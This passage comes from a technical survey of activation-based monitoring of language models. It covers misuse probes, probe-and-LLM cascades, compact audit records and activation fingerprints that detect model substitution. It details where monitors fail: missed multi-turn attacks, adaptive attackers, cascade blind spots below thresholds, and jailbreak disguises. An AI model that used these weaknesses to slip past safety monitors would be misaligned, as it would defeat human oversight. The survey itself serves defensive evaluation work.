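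It is less clear whether a probe can match a language model. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but their main results give that version a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a different weighting, in which missed attacks count a fifth as much, the best probes come first, so the answer depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. The weighted error also hides some weaknesses. For example, the selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash.

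Some test sets were tiny. The false-alarm rates for harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, so that set apparently had only 61 conversations, and one more error would move the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The error bars are also wide, and Kramár and colleagues don't recommend a single design. But the mean and attention weighting failed on long prompts by a margin far too large to be chance.

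Kramár and colleagues also report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

These findings informed the design of the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in the public versions of Gemini. When a probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing with the answer. Kramár and colleagues give no error rates from live traffic, and their experiments cover only what users send, not what the model writes.

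### Probing every layer

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed a probe at Anthropic that also covers the model's answer. The probe is meant to detect exchanges in which a user gets a model to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It produces a score at every token, so the system can stop the model partway through its answer.

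Scoring an unfinished answer causes a problem in training because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards p = 0.5 on that opening.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray token could not decide the result. They also weighted each position's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. Positions that the probe rates as harmless then hardly affect training, while a confident false alarm counts heavily, which is appropriate when one alarm ends the answer. Each change improved the probe, and the two together worked best. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token average because it needs only one stored number.

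The probe takes in the activations of every layer, joined into one long vector. Since the score is a sum, the software can calculate it one layer at a time:

z = b + w⁽¹⁾·x⁽¹⁾ + w⁽²⁾·x⁽²⁾ + … + w⁽ᴸ⁾·x⁽ᴸ⁾

Each layer's share can join the total as soon as the layer has finished, so the vectors need not stay in memory.

To test how much the extra layers help, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The test data came from about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the safeguards tried to get weapons information. The researchers set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot traffic. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe also did better than a small language model trained for the task and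 nearly as well as a model about three times as large, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Probes that run on the GPU can use every layer, because only the total score has to leave it. But a developer who stores one layer's activations to train new probes later would be limited to single-layer probes, which are weaker. Cunningham and colleagues tested only one model and one subject, on exchanges cut off at 20,000 tokens, so the loss from using one layer could be smaller for other properties. McKenzie and colleagues got useful results from layer 31 of 80. In their tests, accuracy rose up to about layer 30 and then slowly declined, which suggests starting with the middle of the model if only one layer can be kept.

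### What a probe costs to run

An all-layer linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activations, so it needs 2Ld operations per token, where L is the number of layers and d is the width. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues use 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations.

Those dimensions are wrong. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, as McKenzie and colleagues list, so the probe would need about 667,000 operations. Its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B, has 46 layers.

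The error makes little difference to the conclusion. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 25.6 billion parameters for the model plus 1.4 billion for its vocabulary, so each token takes about 54 billion operations.

| Computation for one token | Operations |
|---|---|
| All-layer probe, with the published dimensions | 377,000 |
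| All-layer probe, with the correct dimensions | 667,000 |
| A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| Forward pass of Gemma 3 27B | 54 billion |

With the correct dimensions, the probe adds about 0.0012% to the model's arithmetic. Even a small separate monitor would need 12,000 times as many operations as the probe. The Gemini probes need a little more computation because they first pass each activation through a small network 100 units wide. On one layer of a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, this would take about 1.1 million operations, or 0.002% of the forward pass.

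Counting operations underestimates the slowdown. When Blum and colleagues ran small programs of this kind inside a serving system, throughput fell by an average of 1.84%, over a thousand times what the arithmetic would suggest for a linear probe. Much of the difference probably comes from starting extra programs on the GPU and moving data between them.

The calculation also assumes that the activations already exist. An outside auditor who has only the text and the weights must rerun the model, at 54 billion operations per token, before using the probe.

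### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

McKenzie and colleagues set their monitors to flag 1% of harmless conversations. Their best probe then caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. In a service with 100 bad requests among 100,000, a probe with those error rates would catch 43 of them and raise 999 false alarms. Blocking users based on these flags would be hard to justify, but with a lower threshold the probe can serve as the first stage of a cascade.

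McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe scores every conversation. The conversations with scores closest to the median also go to a language model, and the system averages the two scores. For most of the language models they tested, this worked better than either monitor alone. For example, the cascade matched a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task and run on every conversation, while sending that model only the 40% where the probe was least certain. Only the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, gained no accuracy from the probe, but the cascade achieved similar results with far less compute.

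The median rule would not work unchanged in a live service. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly between the two groups. If only 0.1% of requests are bad, the median falls among harmless requests, and the rule would send those to the second monitor.

Fixed thresholds avoid this. The Gemini cascade has two, τ₁ and τ₂, and p is the probe's score for the whole request:

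f = 0 (let the request through) if p ≤ τ₁

f = the language model's verdict if τ₁ < p < τ₂

f = 1 (flag the request) if p ≥ τ₂

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide more of the prompts, working inward from both ends of its score range and always choosing the end where each avoided call adds the least error. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies prompts that the language model gets wrong.

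Kramár and colleagues report that deferring about 8% of prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. They also report that a cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the inference cost. It is unclear how the 8% and the 1/50 fit together, because if every prompt cost the same, deferring 8% of them would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on all of them. An appendix puts the deferral rate at about 3%, which would still cost about 1/33 as much. The deferred prompts may have been shorter than average, or the 1/50 may come from different thresholds.

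The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash alone is also fairly weak, because most of the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test data. The reduction in compute is much more certain, since the cascade cuts the language model's work by more than 90% even on the least favourable of these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, was less accurate than Flash as the second monitor at every level of spending.

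### A cascade on live traffic

Anthropic's system has only one threshold, so the probe can call for a second check but cannot refuse a request by itself. If the score is high enough, a version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, trained for this task, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

It makes sense to keep the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes. On the attack data, their rankings agreed less than those of two language models did, and combining the probe with the larger language model gave the best results of any pair.

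Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's decisions normally do not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second monitor, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It used about 40 times less compute than an earlier Anthropic system that ran one language model on every exchange. That figure is plausible because checking only 5.5% of traffic would reduce compute by a factor of 18, and the newer second monitor needed about a third as much compute to run.

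The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first published version, but higher than the 0.036% of production traffic refused by a cascade of two language models with no probe. Adding the probe reduced compute to about an eighth of that cascade's while refusals rose by more than a third, although the two systems guarded different models and may have handled different traffic. These rates also combine correct and mistaken refusals, so an auditor cannot tell from them how many were mistakes or how many harmful requests got through.

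To test the system's protection, Cunningham and colleagues relied on paid testers who tried to break it. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That rate, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, is the lowest of the four systems Anthropic compared, but a second find would have doubled it to about 0.010, above the 0.009 of the two systems before it. The test supports the claim that the probe saved compute without an obvious loss of protection, but it is too small to establish that protection improved.

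### What the first threshold hides

The cascade misses every bad request that the probe scores below the first threshold, which limits its recall. Suppose the probe sends 5,500 of 100,000 requests to the second monitor, including 90 of the 100 bad ones. If the second monitor flags 80 of those 90 and also flags 20 harmless requests, precision and recall are both 80%. Even a perfect second monitor could raise recall only to 90%.

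To find any of the missing ten, the operator has to check some of the requests that passed, as OpenAI's layered system does.

The operator also has to decide which scores to keep. A single score per request takes almost no space, but an auditor who has only the mean cannot tell whether ten tokens stood out. Keeping every token's score takes 2 bytes per token, or 2 MB for a million-token prompt, and makes it possible to try another combining rule or threshold later without rerunning the model. Attention weighting also requires storing each token's weight, which doubles the record's size, and MultiMax requires one score per head. Also logging the thresholds and the probe's version would let an auditor establish why one request received a second check and another did not.

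## Can a record keep only the signals that are active or have changed?

A record of a few dozen active signals per token lets an auditor investigate more questions than a stored probe score, which covers only the one question the probe's developers chose. Such a record can still be about 75 times smaller than the activations of a single layer. Researchers have tested several signals of this kind, mostly as alarms rather than as logs for a later audit. Records that keep only changes have a firm error bound, but there is hardly any evidence on how well they work for language models.

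### On/off patterns in small networks

The idea is older than today's language models. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used it to warn when a network in a car was given an image unlike those in its training data. They recorded each neuron in one late layer as a single bit, 1 if its output was above zero and 0 otherwise. This suits networks that use the ReLU function, which turns every negative value into zero, so each neuron is either on or off.

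The monitor is built after training by running the training images through the network again and storing the activation patterns of those it classifies correctly, with a separate set for each class. In operation, the monitor compares a new image's pattern with the set for the class the network has chosen, and raises a warning if every stored pattern differs from it in more than γ bits. With γ = 1, for example, the stored pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000.

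Cheng and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They monitored 40 neurons, which takes five bytes per image. Their percentages are consistent with the network getting 119 of 10,000 test images wrong.

| Bits that may differ (γ) | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

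Cheng and colleagues emphasise that nearly a third of the warnings at γ = 2 corresponded to real errors, but the monitor missed five out of six errors at that setting.

The method does not transfer easily to a large language model. The data structure storing the patterns can handle only about 200 neurons in practice. The residual stream of Kimi K2 Thinking has 7,168 numbers, and since they have no natural "off" state, a pattern of their signs would almost never repeat. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also describes monitors that store each neuron's lowest and highest value during training. These work without an off state, but they miss an unusual combination of values if each value is within its stored range. Both kinds of monitor detect unfamiliar inputs rather than harmful ones, so a common type of misuse would raise no alarm.

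### Autoencoder features as a record

A sparse autoencoder provides the on/off signals that the residual stream lacks. It multiplies the activation x by a large matrix to get a strength for every feature, keeps the strongest few, and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix turns the remaining strengths f back into an approximation of the activation:

f = TopK(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

Suppose the autoencoder has 65,536 features and keeps 64 per token. Each feature's index fits in 2 bytes, because 65,536 is 2¹⁶. With its strength rounded to 1 byte, a token takes 64 × 3 = 192 bytes, compared with 14,336 for the full vector. Storing Goodfire's 3 billion tokens this way would take 576 GB instead of 43 TB.

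This takes more computation than a probe, because the software must calculate all 65,536 strengths to find the top 64. For Kimi K2 Thinking, that is 2 × 7,168 × 65,536, or about 940 million operations per token, roughly 1.4% of the model's arithmetic. The first matrix also takes about 0.94 GB of GPU memory. The second can stay with the auditor, who needs it only to rebuild activations later. Blum and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 10% for one layer, which is a better guide than this calculation.

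The record leaves out the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, which is everything in the activation that the 64 features do not express. This error can include a concept the autoencoder never learned a feature for, or one whose feature ranked 65th on that token. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, point out that keeping only 64 features loses some information because it sets nearly all the strengths to zero. An operator could store the length of e in another 2 bytes per token, so that an auditor would know how much was missing, though not what it was.

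### Probes on features and probes on raw activations

If features kept everything important, a probe trained on them should do about as well as one trained on the full vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained several kinds of probe on the raw activations of the last token, and others on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

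Autoencoder features did not improve the probes. With plenty of balanced training data on Gemma-2-9B, choosing the probe with the best validation score would have meant using a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Features also gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong. Autoencoders that keep more features per token produced better probes, so a smaller record is probably less useful.

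Feature probes often did worse than raw probes when the test data differed from the training data. For example, a single feature recognised English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. An auditor searching a feature record for a topic could miss relevant entries for the same reason.

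Such comparisons also depend on how each probe uses the text. With only the last token, feature probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. But when the raw probes also used the whole text, through attention weighting, the feature probes' share fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins in 46 tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

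Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI got more favourable results with GPT-4o and an autoencoder of about 512,000 features. Probes using each feature's highest value across the text beat probes using the last token's raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. With plenty of training data, 10 features were enough for competitive detection of harassment. But they did not test an attention-weighted probe on raw activations, so part of the advantage may come from using the whole text. The feature probes also generalised worse than the raw ones in two of four tests on a different kind of text.

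Both teams trained probes on a selection of features, so an auditor with all 64 active features per token might do somewhat better. Neither team rounded the strengths to 1 byte. Even with these limits, the results suggest that a feature record is good for finding familiar behaviour but weaker for behaviour that looks different from the training examples. Investigations often concern the second kind, so the text and weights are also worth keeping for recomputation.

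One practical advantage of features is that people can attach descriptions to them, but these descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, while its automatic description read "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who searched the descriptions for Italy would not find this feature. The record should therefore store feature numbers and the exact version of the autoencoder, and auditors should use descriptions only as a search aid.

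### Rules over named events

Another way to get readable signals is to define them first and train a detector for each. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, telling someone to click a link, and discussing taxes. A language model wrote example sentences for each element. The team then prompted the monitored model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations. A small network trained on these activations gives the probability of each element at every token.

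Rules then combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for a scam that impersonates a tax authority is:

threaten AND taxation

For phishing messages, it is:

create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

An element counts as present if it appears anywhere in a chosen window, normally the whole conversation. A chat about taxes triggers the first rule only if it also contains a threat.

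Rozenfeld and colleagues built GAVEL to raise alarms, but its output would also make a very small record. Its 23 yes-or-no values fit in 3 bytes, which could be stored for each token or once for a whole conversation. An auditor could apply a new rule to the stored values without rerunning the model, but detecting a new element would still require the activations. The whole-conversation summary also loses the order of events, so a conversation with a threat in a piece of fiction at the start and a tax question much later would look the same as a scam.

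On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an AUC of at least 0.98 for each of nine kinds of misuse. It flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations written to resemble each kind. Separate classifiers trained on whole categories of misuse had nearly as high an average AUC, 0.97 compared with GAVEL's 0.99, but flagged about 7% of the harmless conversations. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds per token to the model's 31.8. Unlike the "living room" feature, the elements also worked across languages. Trained only on English sentences, GAVEL caught 86–98% of the Spanish and Mandarin examples in four kinds of misuse.

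A language model wrote those test conversations too, so they may have been easier than real ones. On 1,000 harmless conversations from two public collections, GAVEL flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum. At the UltraChat rate, 100,000 harmless requests would produce about 8,800 false alarms. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, a report on the method's presentation at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, describes GAVEL as a research project.

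In *Real-Time Intrinsic State Analysis of Neural Networks via Instrumented Characteristic Regions*, Start and Lunney propose an even simpler record. Developers would find small regions of a model whose activity corresponds to some internal state, then count activations in those regions while the model runs. The counters could add little overhead, but Start and Lunney give no measurements.

### Counting how much work each expert does

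*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for outside regulators to monitor mixture-of-experts models using only the total work each expert does during prefill. The provider would release these totals but not the prompt, the answer or the activations. Lv and colleagues measured the totals by counting the GPU threads that ran for each expert. On one model, they confirmed that the thread counts rose linearly with the number of tokens the router had sent.

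The record is small because it holds one total per expert in each layer, however long the prompt is. Kimi K2 Thinking has 60 layers with 384 experts each, so it would produce 23,040 totals. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, these would take up 46 KB at 2 bytes each, while storing the router's choice at every token would take 5.4 MB.

RouteScan turns the counts in each layer into shares, so that long and short prompts are comparable. It also calculates how widely the layer spread the work. If pₑ is the share of expert e, the effective number of experts is

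exp(−Σ pₑ ln pₑ)

Two experts that each do half the work give a value of 2. Four experts that do 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the work give only 1.18, although all four were active. A selection step then keeps the values that consistently separate harmful from harmless prompts across several datasets, and a linear classifier turns them into a score.

Lv and colleagues made harmless versions of harmful prompts by replacing the harmful expressions and keeping the structure. When they plotted the prompts by similarity, without using the labels, the two groups overlapped substantially. A second method, which did use the labels, found a direction that separated the groups with an F1 score of 0.892 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Harmfulness therefore seems to affect the expert counts, but less than other differences between prompts do.

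The final detector did better, with an AUC between 0.919 and 0.9985 and accuracy between 84.6% and 98.5%. Lv and colleagues tested it with four open models on two types of GPU, each time leaving one of the harmful datasets out of training and testing on that dataset.

These results do not show that RouteScan would work on real traffic. The tests had roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. At 98.5% accuracy on both groups, a service with 100 harmful requests among 100,000 would get about 1,500 false alarms and 98 correct ones. The paired prompts also differ only in their harmful words, so the detector may have learned how the router handles those words rather than anything about the user's intent.

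Lv and colleagues trained the detector partly on one type of jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and tested it on two other types. The AUC was at least 0.954, although one F1 score fell to 0.848 because the alarm threshold did not transfer well. The harmless prompts in this test had no disguise, so the detector could have scored well by recognising the disguise alone, and it might then flag harmless role-play. A fairer test would put the same disguise around harmless requests.

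The counts reveal little about the prompt. When Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct invented medical prompts from the counts, they recovered no names, dates or other exact details, but they could predict somewhat better than chance whether a prompt concerned cancer (AUC 0.746).

RouteScan covers only the prompt, so it would miss misconduct that begins in the model's answer. It could also be difficult to run on a busy server, which processes tokens from several users together, because a thread count for the whole batch would mix their requests. The provider could instead count the router's choices in software for each user, but the regulator would then have to rely on the provider's software.

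### Storing only what changes

A delta record applies to any signal, whether it is a raw activation, a feature strength or a probe score. For each number, the software remembers the last value r that it stored. When a new value x arrives:

if |x − r| > δ, store x and set r = x

if |x − r| ≤ δ, store nothing

The auditor fills each gap with the last stored value, so the error is zero at stored values and at most δ elsewhere. *DeltaLLM* (2025) uses the same rule to skip calculations in a language model's attention, and *Exploiting Symmetric Temporally Sparse BPTT for Efficient RNN Training* (2023) describes an earlier form for recurrent networks.

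Here is a short series with δ = 0.5.

| Step | True value | Difference from last stored value | Stored? | Value in the record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | – | yes | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | no | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | no | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | yes | 2.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | no | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.4 | yes | 6.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | yes | 2.9 | 0 |
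| 8 | 3.2 | 0.3 | no | 2.9 | 0.3 |

The record captures the slow drift in steps 1 to 5 because it compares each value with the last stored one. If it compared each value with the one just before, every difference would be 0.2 and it would store nothing. The error would reach 0.8 by step 5 and could keep growing without limit. The brief spike at step 6 takes two entries, one for the rise and one for the return. A spike of 0.4 above the last stored value would not be recorded, however important it was.

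The bound applies to each number separately, so many small errors can add up. A linear probe that uses the record instead of the true activation can be wrong by as much as

δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If a score is a weighted sum of 7,168 signals, each with a weight of size 0.01, and each recorded signal can be off by up to δ = 0.1, the score can be off by up to about 7.2. That is enough to turn a confident alarm into a confident all-clear. If the errors were independent and evenly spread between −δ and δ, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.05. But related signals may well shift together, which can make the error much larger, so an operator who needs a particular score should store it too.

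A delta record, which stores only the numbers that have changed, needs 2 bytes for each number's position and 2 for its value. For a 7,168-number vector, it is smaller than the full vector only if fewer than half of the numbers change at each token. It is as small as the 192-byte feature record only if no more than 48 numbers change, or 0.7%.

Losing an entry also does more harm in a delta record than in an ordinary log. If the entry at step 4 disappeared, the record would still give 2.0 at step 5, and nothing would show that the error had exceeded δ. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that records changes in the state of cloud services for AI agents that diagnose faults. To handle lost entries, the system stores periodic full snapshots and a count of dropped entries. A reader can then start from the latest snapshot and distinguish a period without changes from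 one with missing entries. A delta record of activations would need both the snapshots and the count.

In tests on cloud software, He and Yu's format took up 96.4% less space than a standard text-based one. Much of that saving is specific to operational logs, 80–90% of which consists of repeated labels and unchanged details, according to studies they cite. Activations contain no repeated labels, so the result shows little about them.

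### Change between tokens, layers and model versions

A delta record of activations could store only the changes between consecutive tokens, consecutive layers or versions of a model. No published study appears to have tested any of these as an audit record for a language model. The closest evidence comes from work on reducing memory use, network traffic or computation.

Nearby tokens tend to have similar keys and values. *CacheGen* (2023), a system for sending key-value caches over a network, uses this similarity by dividing a text into groups of ten tokens. It encodes the keys and values of the first token independently and those of the other nine as differences from the first. *LagKV* (2025) relies on the same similarity. *VarRate* (2026) stores exact data for tokens at regular intervals and encodes the others relative to nearby ones. It does this before the model rotates the keys to mark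 their positions, because keys are much harder to compress afterwards.

All three methods work on the cache, and none uses a delta record's threshold. The residual stream may be less suitable, because the delta rule for recurrent networks relies on an internal state that carries over from step to step and often changes slowly. In a transformer, each token starts with its own vector, and neighbouring tokens such as "contract" and "lapsed" need not have similar ones.

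Recording only changes suits diffusion language models better, because they revise all the tokens of a text over many steps, so the same token has an activation at every step. *DyLLM* (2026) reports that the output of attention hardly changes between steps for most tokens, and recomputes later parts of a layer only for the rest. But small changes accumulate here too. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap between the sets of active signals in one diffusion model stayed steady from each step to the next but fell quickly over many steps. So each new value again has to be compared with the last stored value, rather than with the value from the previous step.

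Between layers, the difference is exactly what a layer adds to the residual stream, xₙ − xₙ₋₁ = aₙ + mₙ. A delta record would list the numbers that each layer changed substantially. This could help an auditor find where a piece of information entered the computation, but the record would have to include a full starting vector of 14,336 bytes for every token. That vector alone is 75 times the size of the feature record for one layer.

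Comparing model versions requires running the same text through both. This happens naturally during training because the same examples come up repeatedly. In *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Compression with Guarantees* (2022), machines send each other only a compressed version of the change in an example's activations since it last appeared, which made training up to 4.3 times faster. This requires the machines to keep the earlier activations of every example, as *Clapping* (2025) explains. In a deployed service, users rarely send exactly the same text twice, so the operator needs a fixed set of reference prompts.

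### Logging how far a changing model has moved

Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes such a reference set for models that keep learning while in service. After each update, the operator runs the reference prompts and compares the new model's output probabilities with those of the previous version. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical:

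D = Σ p_old ln(p_old / p_new)

The operator adds up these divergences and writes a log entry only when the total since the last entry exceeds a threshold. Each entry contains the total, the time and a code that identifies the weights. A model that never changes produces no entries after the first. The method uses outputs, not activations, so it would miss an internal change that does not affect the answers to the reference prompts.

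Nagaraj warns that the total divergence is not a distance from the original model. Suppose the probability that the model answers "yes" to a reference question rises from 50% to 90%. If this happens in a single update, the divergence is 0.51. If it happens in eight updates of 5 percentage points each, the eight divergences add up to 0.056. With a threshold of 0.1, only the single update produces an entry, although the model reaches 90% either way. A model that keeps switching between 50% and 55% would trigger an entry after about 20 updates, even though it never moves more than 5 percentage points from its starting point.

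The operator could fix both problems by comparing each new version with the version that was current when the last entry was made, as in the delta rule. This would only require keeping the earlier version's output probabilities on the reference prompts.

Even then, a log that cannot detect differences below a certain size will always miss a range of small changes to the weights, as Nagaraj proves. The proof does not establish how large that range is, or whether such changes could be harmful. Nagaraj supports the scheme with proofs and simulations, and concludes that it can narrow the scope of periodic direct inspections of the model but not replace them.

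## How small can a fingerprint of activations be, and what does it prove?

A fingerprint of about 8 bytes per token, twice the size of the text, is enough for an auditor to check whether a particular model processed a particular text. Some published fingerprints are smaller. Fingerprints can be this small because they don't keep enough information to restore the activations, so the auditor has to rerun the model on the stored text and use the fingerprint to check that the rerun matches the original run. A match does not show that the model behaved acceptably, or even that it wrote the text.

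### Storing a vector with fewer bits

An operator who wants to restore the activations later can store each number less precisely. A common method divides every number x by a step size s, rounds the result to a whole number q, and multiplies by s again to restore it:

q = round(x / s)

restored value = s × q

With 1 byte per number, q is an integer from −127 to 127. If the largest absolute value in the vector is 12.7, the step size is 0.1 and no restored number is off by more than 0.05. But one unusually large number reduces the precision of all the others. If the largest absolute value is 127, the step size rises to 1 and every number between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. Software therefore often gives each small group of numbers its own step size.

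If each group of 128 numbers shares a step size, a Kimi K2 Thinking vector needs 56 step sizes, which take up 112 bytes. The whole vector then takes 7,280 bytes at 8 bits per number or 3,696 bytes at 4 bits, down from 14,336. An auditor could still train new probes on such a record, but storing one layer for Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would take 11 TB even at 4 bits.

### Random projection

Checking a recomputed activation against the original takes far less data than reconstructing the original. In random projection, the operator generates k lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, each as long as the activation. For each list, the operator multiplies each number in the activation by the corresponding random number, adds up the products, and stores the sum. The auditor does the same with the recomputed activation and compares the resulting k numbers with the stored ones. Both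 can generate the lists from a shared random seed.

Let v be the difference between the original and the recomputed activation, and let g₁ to g_k be the random lists. The k stored numbers give an estimate of the squared distance between the two activations:

D = [(g₁·v)² + (g₂·v)² + … + (g_k·v)²] / k

Each g·v has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance |v|². Its square therefore has mean |v|² and variance 2|v|⁴. Averaging k such squares divides the variance by k, so D is correct on average and its relative error has a standard deviation of √(2/k). At k = 32, that standard deviation is 25%, however wide the model is. The fingerprint then takes 64 bytes at 2 bytes per number.

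An error of 25% is harmless when the cases to distinguish are far apart. If rounding differences produced a squared distance of about 1 and a different model produced about 100, a threshold of 10 would almost never give a wrong answer.

Searching a large collection for similar activations is much more demanding. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, guarantees that some projection to k numbers keeps all squared distances among n vectors within a fraction ε of their true values if

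k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For a million vectors and ε = 0.2, this bound gives about 3,200 numbers, nearly half the width of Kimi K2 Thinking. It is high because the guarantee covers all of the roughly 500 billion pairs of vectors at once. With 3,200 numbers, the typical error is 2.5%, so a 20% error is eight standard deviations out, which is rare enough even for that many pairs. An auditor checking a fingerprint compares one known pair at a time and usually needs to detect only a large difference.

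### TOPLOC and the largest values

Companies that run open models for customers can save money by secretly using a smaller or less precise model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues developed a fingerprint to detect such substitutions.

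TOPLOC keeps the largest values of the last layer's activations because rounding disturbs them least. Ong and colleagues compared original runs of Llama-3.1-8B with reruns on 2,000 prompts. The exponents, which give each value's rough size in the 16-bit format bf16, agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but for only 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

Every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values and their positions. Storing each pair directly would take 6 bytes. TOPLOC instead fits a polynomial through the 128 points, as a straight line can be fitted through two, and stores its 128 coefficients at 2 bytes each. The calculation uses whole-number remainders to avoid further rounding, and storing the divisor takes another 2 bytes. The total is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, regardless of the model's width.

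To check an answer, the auditor runs the prompt and answer through the model in one prefill, finds the 128 largest recomputed values, and then evaluates the stored polynomial at their positions. If a position was also among the original 128, the polynomial gives the original value; otherwise it gives an arbitrary number. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ. It also rejects the answer if, among the values whose exponents agree, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8.

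| What differed between the original run and the check | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the attention software | at most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| The model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC also detected 16-bit runs presented as 32-bit ones. Even when all the exponents matched, the mantissas differed by at least 27,892 on average, above the limit of 256 for 32-bit runs.

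Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed substitutions. They chose the thresholds after analysing errors from the hardware and precision tests, so the lack of false alarms in those tests is not an independent result. Still, the gap between 28 and 67 is wide, so the method should work for changes as large as these. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs was narrow, and they expect minor prompt edits or slight further training to be much harder to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes recomputing selected blocks of layers, reports its largest advantage over TOPLOC when a provider approximates a block instead of skipping it.

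### DiFR and smaller changes

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss small changes such as lower-precision weights. It introduces two methods that compare a run with a trusted rerun and learn from honest runs how much difference to expect.

Activation-DiFR uses random projection with orthogonal directions. The orthogonality makes little difference to the error formula when k is much smaller than the model's width. The auditor averages the distances between stored and recomputed projections over several tokens, then compares that average with those from honest runs.

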